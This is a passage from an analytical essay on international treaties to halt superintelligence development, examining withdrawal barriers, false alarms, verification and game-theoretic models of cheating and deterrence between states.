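The clause would give some countries more power than others. A halt to sales would hurt B if it bought most of its chips from A, but B might hardly notice if it had its own factories. The clause also would not stop a hidden training run, and a government that thought it was close to superintelligence would gladly give up 60 days of chip deliveries. The clause would work best at an earlier stage, by penalizing B for leaving a doubt unresolved. It would also let A respond without destroying the agreement or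 giving up its own chips. A suspension that ends automatically could also help cooperation survive false alarms.

### Stronger barriers to exit

Scher and colleagues mention three ways to make withdrawal harder but left them out of their draft, preferring minimal methods of deterrence. One is a mutual kill switch, under which the United States and China would each install a device in the other's declared clusters that could permanently shut them down. A country that left to race could then lose its chips within minutes, instead of handing them over during a year-long notice period.

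Each side would have to trust that the other had not secretly disabled the switch in its own clusters. A full test would destroy the chips, so inspectors could check only the parts that lead up to the final step. A fault or a hacker could set off a switch, and the victim might take this for an attack and retaliate. Armed forces would also worry that the device could copy their data.

Using kill switches, like destroying chips, would also make hidden chips more valuable. If A and B each had a million declared chips, 10,000 more at the suspected site would hardly affect the balance until both sides used their switches. A would therefore have good reason not to use its switches while the doubt about the site remained.

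Another barrier is a *multilateral licence*. Several countries would jointly run the kind of chip licensing described earlier, and if one left, the others could stop approving its chips. Finke considers this better than today's situation, in which a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation, but he does not assume that states will achieve it.

Licences would leave states unsure whether the signing keys were secure. If B stole or extracted them, it could license its own chips while appearing to depend on everyone else. A late licence might also result from a political dispute, a technical fault or the start of a breakout by the country that failed to sign, and the others would have only hours to work out which. Licences do have one clear advantage over kill switches. The chips can be restarted, so states could use licences to enforce a temporary suspension as well as to deter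 withdrawal.

The remaining option is to put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the chips if their owner withdrew. Owners would have to trust the host not to seize the chips in an ordinary dispute or copy the models on them. Other members would have to watch both the owner and the host, since a small country holding hundreds of thousands of chips might be tempted to use them itself or might give in to threats from the owner. Few governments would place military computers abroad on these terms, so the most sensitive clusters would probably stay at home.

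All three barriers apply to chips that monitors know about. They would make it harder for an honest but worried A to leave, but would not remove any chips from B's suspected site. They would suit an agreement with very good detection of hidden clusters, but could trap honest members if detection was poor.

### Resuming development by agreement

Members could also relax the limits together. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions, including a years-long record of solving AI alignment problems, expert consensus that the alignment methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Miotti's treaty would let its future agency lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

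Evidence from safety tests may also be inconclusive. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. After the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A condition based on the first result would have let development resume too early.

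The decision rules could also favour a cheat. Under the MIRI agreement, either founder can block a higher training limit. If B is secretly training larger models, it benefits while A keeps to the limit, so B has a reason to argue for caution and prolong the halt. An honest B that worried about safety would argue and vote the same way, so A could not tell from B's vote whether B was cheating.

Finke's proposal would weaken this veto. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. B could not hold A to the limits indefinitely by refusing every proposal, because an extension would also need A's consent. A could also leave by refusing an extension, without having to accuse anyone or give up its chips.

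Finke warns that if an agreement had a fixed end date, developers would use the remaining time to prepare for rapid development. In the agreement's final year, many countries might be lawfully building data centres and hiring researchers, which would make it much harder for monitors to recognise a state that had resumed development early.

### Pauses by companies

A company that promises to pause on its own faces a similar problem under fewer constraints. Anthropic had pledged to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

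The reasoning resembles A's fear of complying while B cheats, although Anthropic's competitors had no binding promise to break. A company often cannot measure its lead, because rivals keep their best models secret until release. If it doubts that it is ahead, it can treat that doubt as a reason to continue, without giving notice or surrendering any chips. Finke encourages companies to adapt their existing conditions for releasing models so that governments could use them to relax an agreement. The adapted conditions would have to depend on whether a model was safe, regardless of how close the nearest competitor was.

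## How repeated alarms affect cooperation

Scher and colleagues think their halt could last for decades, and state B's site is unlikely to be the only one to raise doubts in that time. Suppose each year has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and any false alarm ends the agreement. The agreement's chance of surviving n years is then 0.95^n, which is 60 percent for 10 years, 36 percent for 20 and 21 percent for 30. For the agreement to have a 90 percent chance of lasting 30 years, the yearly risk could be no more than about 0.35 percent.

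If each false alarm suspends cooperation for one year, cooperation holds for 1/(1 + 0.05), or about 95 percent, of the time over the long run. With five-year suspensions, the share would be 80 percent.

These figures assume that the risk is the same every year. It would probably be higher at first, while monitors lack a complete register of chips. If the risk were 20 percent in each of the first two years and 3 percent after that, an agreement that any false alarm could end would have a 50 percent chance of lasting ten years.

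### Why anyone would punish a probable false alarm

Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) explains why the members of a business cartel might suspend cooperation even when the alarm is probably false. The firms agree to produce less so that the price stays high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price could mean that somebody is cheating or just that demand is weak.

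In the model, the firms choose a trigger price in advance. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then restrict production again. No firm ever cheats, and they all know that weak demand caused the low price. They still carry out the punishment, because each firm would gain by overproducing if the others ignored low prices.

Green and Porter give an example with figures close to those estimated for an American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. Each week of cooperation has a 2.5 percent chance of setting off a ten-week price war, so the cartel cooperates about 80 percent of the time. The price wars sustain the cartel in this example, although economists had often read such wars as a sign that a cartel was failing.

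A simplified version of the model fits an arms control agreement. Each year, B chooses to comply or cheat. B gains g from one year of cheating. The probability of an alarm is f if B complies and d if it cheats. V is the value to B of continued cooperation, counting all future years, and W is the value of its future at the start of a punishment phase. The discount factor r, between 0 and 1, is the weight B gives to a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now.

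If B complies, its future is worth r[(1 − f)V + fW]. If it cheats, it gains g now, but its future is worth only r[(1 − d)V + dW]. Compliance therefore pays when

g ≤ r(d − f)(V − W)

The right side is the extra risk of punishment that cheating brings, multiplied by what punishment costs B and discounted by a year.

Suppose a year of cooperation is worth 1 unit to B and a year of suspension is worth nothing. Let f be 5 percent, d 50 percent and r 0.9. With one-year suspensions, W = rV and V = 1 + r[(1 − f)V + fW], so V ≈ 9.57 and W ≈ 8.61. The right side is 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.96, or about 0.39, so B will comply as long as a year of cheating gains it no more than 39 percent of the value of a year of cooperation.

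The table shows how the result changes with longer suspensions and with weaker monitoring.

| Suspension after each alarm | Long-run share of time in cooperation | V | Largest g deterred if d = 50% | Largest g deterred if d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 9.6 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 5 years | 80% | 8.4 | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| 10 years | 67% | 7.7 | 2.04 | 0.23 |
| Permanent | 0% | 6.9 | 2.79 | 0.31 |

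Permanent punishment deters cheating even when the gain is seven times as large as a one-year suspension could deter. It also makes the agreement worth 28 percent less to B if B never cheats, because a false alarm will eventually end the agreement.

### When alarms carry little information

As d approaches f, the right side of the condition shrinks to zero. If B is as likely to set off an alarm by complying as by cheating, even the harshest punishment gives it no reason to comply.

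This can happen even if monitoring works fairly well at each site. In the earlier Bayes example, a suspicious power signal appeared at 80 percent of violating sites and 10 percent of innocent ones. Suppose any such signal in B's territory counts as an alarm. If B has ten innocent sites, the chance of at least one signal is 65 percent, rising to 93 percent if B adds one secret cluster. With 50 innocent sites, the two figures are 99.5 and 99.9 percent. An alarm is then almost no evidence that B is cheating, so punishing B for it would be useless as well as unfair.

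A better trigger is an event that only a cheating party is likely to cause. If an alarm means that inspectors followed up a power signal and found a cluster, d is 48 percent in the same example (80 percent of 60 percent) and f is zero. Even permanent punishment would then lose a compliant B nothing, and it would deter cheating for gains of up to 4.3 units. The agreement can leave many doubts unpunished if inspectors prove enough of the real violations. But they need access to find proof, so refusing access would have to count as an alarm too.

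Economists have also studied whether punishment in such a cartel should be mild and frequent or harsh and rare. In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) showed that Green and Porter's cartel can achieve its best symmetric result with only two levels of production rather than a graduated scale. Pearce explained in 1992 that milder punishment over a wider range of signals is generally less efficient, because the wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well (quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986*, 2010).

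The numerical case shows the same effect. Suppose a stricter trigger lowers d from 50 to 30 percent and f from 5 to 1 percent. A suspension of about a year and a half would then deter the same gain as the one-year suspension did, and a compliant B would lose less than a third as much to false alarms.

That is a serious argument against responding to every weak signal with a small penalty. It applies less well to the choice between a suspension and a war, because a cartel can always recover from its harshest punishment, while states might not recover from a war. Firms in a cartel also cannot single out a suspect, so a price war hurts all of them, whereas other states could withhold chips from B alone.

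States would have more trouble meeting the model's requirement that all parties see the same signal. Green and Porter's firms all see the same price, so they agree on when a punishment starts and ends. But A may act on satellite pictures that it will not show to B. If B does not know that an alarm has occurred, it may mistake A's suspension for a breach and respond with one of its own. A public trigger, such as a missed deadline for access, would avoid this.

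### Whether cheating pays

A price war also leaves nothing behind that stops firms from cooperating again, whereas a year of unrestricted AI training would leave more capable models and possibly a superintelligence.

If superintelligence gives its first owner decisive power, the threat of later punishment won't deter anyone. An essay in Lawfare, an online law and national security publication, argues against an AI race but describes the possible prize as "absolute, unassailable military dominance". It adds that a war could mean annihilation for the loser. Scher and colleagues also accept that a superintelligence under its owner's control might bring unrivalled economic, military or technological power.

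On this view, a cautious government may feel it has to cheat. If it complies while its rival cheats, it could lose its independence for good, and no inspector's report or sanction would restore it. In the numerical case, even if every violation set off an alarm, the threat of permanent punishment could deter cheating only if the gain were worth less than about 5.9 years of cooperation. A government would surely value dominance, or safety from another's dominance, far more than that. Monitoring can then help only if it leads somebody to stop the project before it finishes.

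Raising estimates of the damage from a disaster may not help either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive because a state that waits can expect to survive. In the paper's model of the race, waiting does not reduce the risk of catastrophe, so the expected damage does not affect the decision to deploy. This is plausible if rivals will go ahead regardless, but an agreement that most states keep would make waiting safer.

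Scher and colleagues hold that nobody can win the race. Their draft opens with the warning that superintelligence would lead to everyone's death. They think developers are far from being able to control it, because much easier problems, such as stopping users from getting around a model's safeguards, are still unsolved. A secret project would face the same difficulties with fewer people to check its work, and if it succeeded, its owners would die with everyone else. For a government that believes this, g is negative, and the condition for compliance holds even without monitoring.

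*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws a more moderate conclusion. It describes the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. Suppose A values mutual restraint at 10, building superintelligence alone at 8, an open race at 3, and holding back while B builds it at 0. If q is the chance that B holds back, restraint is better for A when 10q > 8q + 3(1 − q), or when q is above 60 percent. A would therefore comply at its post-inspection suspicion of 26 percent, but not at its earlier suspicion of 47 percent. Imperfect verification can work, though the level of trust it has to provide depends on how each state values the outcomes.

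The danger then comes from governments that don't share these beliefs. A leader who considers extinction nine times as bad as a safe victory is good would find building superintelligence in secret attractive if the chance of extinction seemed lower than 10 percent. Scher and colleagues say many experts put that chance at roughly 10 percent. Leaders also change. If two countries have five leaders each over 20 years, and each leader has an independent 10 percent chance of thinking the risk worth taking, the chance that at least one does is 65 percent.

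Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control must seem before states pause out of self-interest. In their model, two states choose once between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of losing control. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas imply that both race if losing control seems less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it seems more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. If one state is clearly ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

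The model includes no monitoring and gives both states the same estimate of the cost. Roussel and colleagues leave differing estimates to later work, although the government with the lowest estimate is the most likely to cheat.

A government may also cheat without wanting superintelligence. A training run slightly above the limit could produce a better military or commercial model with little risk of extinction. The gain from such a breach, g, is positive but modest, and the cheater can still be punished, so Green and Porter's reasoning applies reasonably well.

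### A breakout that monitors may miss

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between two countries in which monitoring detects cheating only some of the time. Both countries pay for monitoring, and each then either pauses or secretly advances. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if they race openly, while a country that cheats without a response gets 3.2. If monitors expose the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. If they expose it too late, the other country can no longer punish it.

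Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 percent, because its expected payoff (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2) then falls to approximately 2.5, the payoff from complying. Deterrence can therefore work even against a breakout that would bring decisive power, if detection can still come in time. But the necessary chance of detection depends heavily on the value of a breakout, and would rise to 95 percent if that value were 32 instead of 3.2.

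Deterrence is also a weaker standard than prevention. With a 32 percent chance of detection, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, but Scher and colleagues write that a breakout cannot be allowed to happen "even once". Reducing the chance of success to 5 percent would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, which in Gan's example is more than four times the most either country would pay for.

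The time available to respond also shrinks during a pause if countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. At the start, a lagging country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a paused leader. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Monitoring has to intensify to keep pace, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months.

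For comparison, Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, includes a five-year pause. Growth in computing power strongly affects the date in Gan's model, so limiting chip production should help an agreement last longer. The MIRI agreement permits such limits but does not require them.

More evenly matched rivals have less time. If the trailing country has as much computing power as the leader and is six months behind in capability, it can catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's basic monitoring cost, an agreement between the two could not start.

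In Gan's model, if racing carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout by restarting. The other country can foresee this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it. The threat becomes credible after about six months of pause, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, but the agreement can then last only until about month 10. States that fear a race this much would need another punishment, such as sanctions or sabotage.

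Gan assumes that every finding is true and notes that false ones could make agreement harder. The same payoffs give a rough idea of the effect. If a false finding restarts the race with probability f, restraint is worth only 2.5 − 1.5f. The necessary chance of timely detection becomes

(0.7 + 1.5f)/2.2

That is 35 percent if f is 5 percent, and 45 percent if f is 20 percent. False alarms therefore raise the standard that monitoring must meet and make the agreement less valuable to its members.

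Reducing what a cheat can gain also helps keep an agreement stable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that an agreement is most stable when defecting first adds least to a state's chance of winning the race. If compliant members keep their chips under monitoring, they can restart quickly and the cheat's lead stays small. The MIRI agreement lets members keep monitored chips while they stay, but a member that lawfully leaves because it suspects cheating must give up the chips it would need to catch up.

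### Temporary responses in the plans

Few of the plans provide a response to doubt that is both measured and temporary.

| Plan | Response when doubt remains | Measured and temporary? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement and book draft, declared chips | Owner powers the chips off until monitors clear them | Yes, but with no time limit |
| MIRI agreement and book draft, suspected undeclared site | Tolerate it, take Protective Action or withdraw | No |
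| 2023 compute-cap treaty | Negotiate, report to the UN Security Council or withdraw | No |
| Finke's proposal | Withdraw, or refuse to extend the agreement after five years | No |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Sabotage the project, with room to escalate | Can be measured, but has no agreed trigger or end |

The MIRI agreement and the book draft therefore offer the worst combination of responses to doubts about B's site. If A tolerates the doubt, V − W is zero and B loses nothing by causing more alarms. If A attacks or breaks the agreement, each false alarm could end the agreement, as in the calculation that gave a 36 percent chance of surviving 20 years.

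With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year, Finke's five-year agreement would have a 77 percent chance of reaching its first renewal without one. Refusing to renew would end the agreement for everyone, so it is a late and blunt response to a doubt about one site.

Sabotage can be limited and repeated, as Stuxnet was. But if a rival attacks on private suspicion alone, the target may not know what it did to provoke the attack, and then it cannot learn what behaviour would avoid the next one.

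Suspending trade benefits, as sketched earlier, would fill part of the gap but would deter little. If those benefits make up a quarter of what the agreement is worth to B, B would lose about 0.04 units in a 60-day suspension. With d at 50 percent and f at 5 percent, that would deter only violations that gain B less than 2 percent of the value of a year's cooperation. It might persuade B to open a hall that it had no strong reason to keep closed, but it would not stop a serious training programme.

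The agreement could add to this effect by giving members more to lose. Green and Porter observe that the best cartel may be one that makes cooperation attractive rather than one that punishes severely. In the numerical case, doubling the yearly value of cooperation doubles the gain from cheating that a suspension of any length can deter. An AI agreement could offer more generous access to chips and approved models, as long as members could withdraw that access from a suspect.

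Punishment could also depend on how strong the evidence is. A state that refused access or had an unexplained cluster would lose benefits for a short time, while a state proven to have done banned training would lose them for much longer. Because innocent states would rarely trigger the longer penalty, it could be severe without making the agreement much less valuable to them. Neither penalty would stop a government that expected to finish a superintelligence before anyone could respond.
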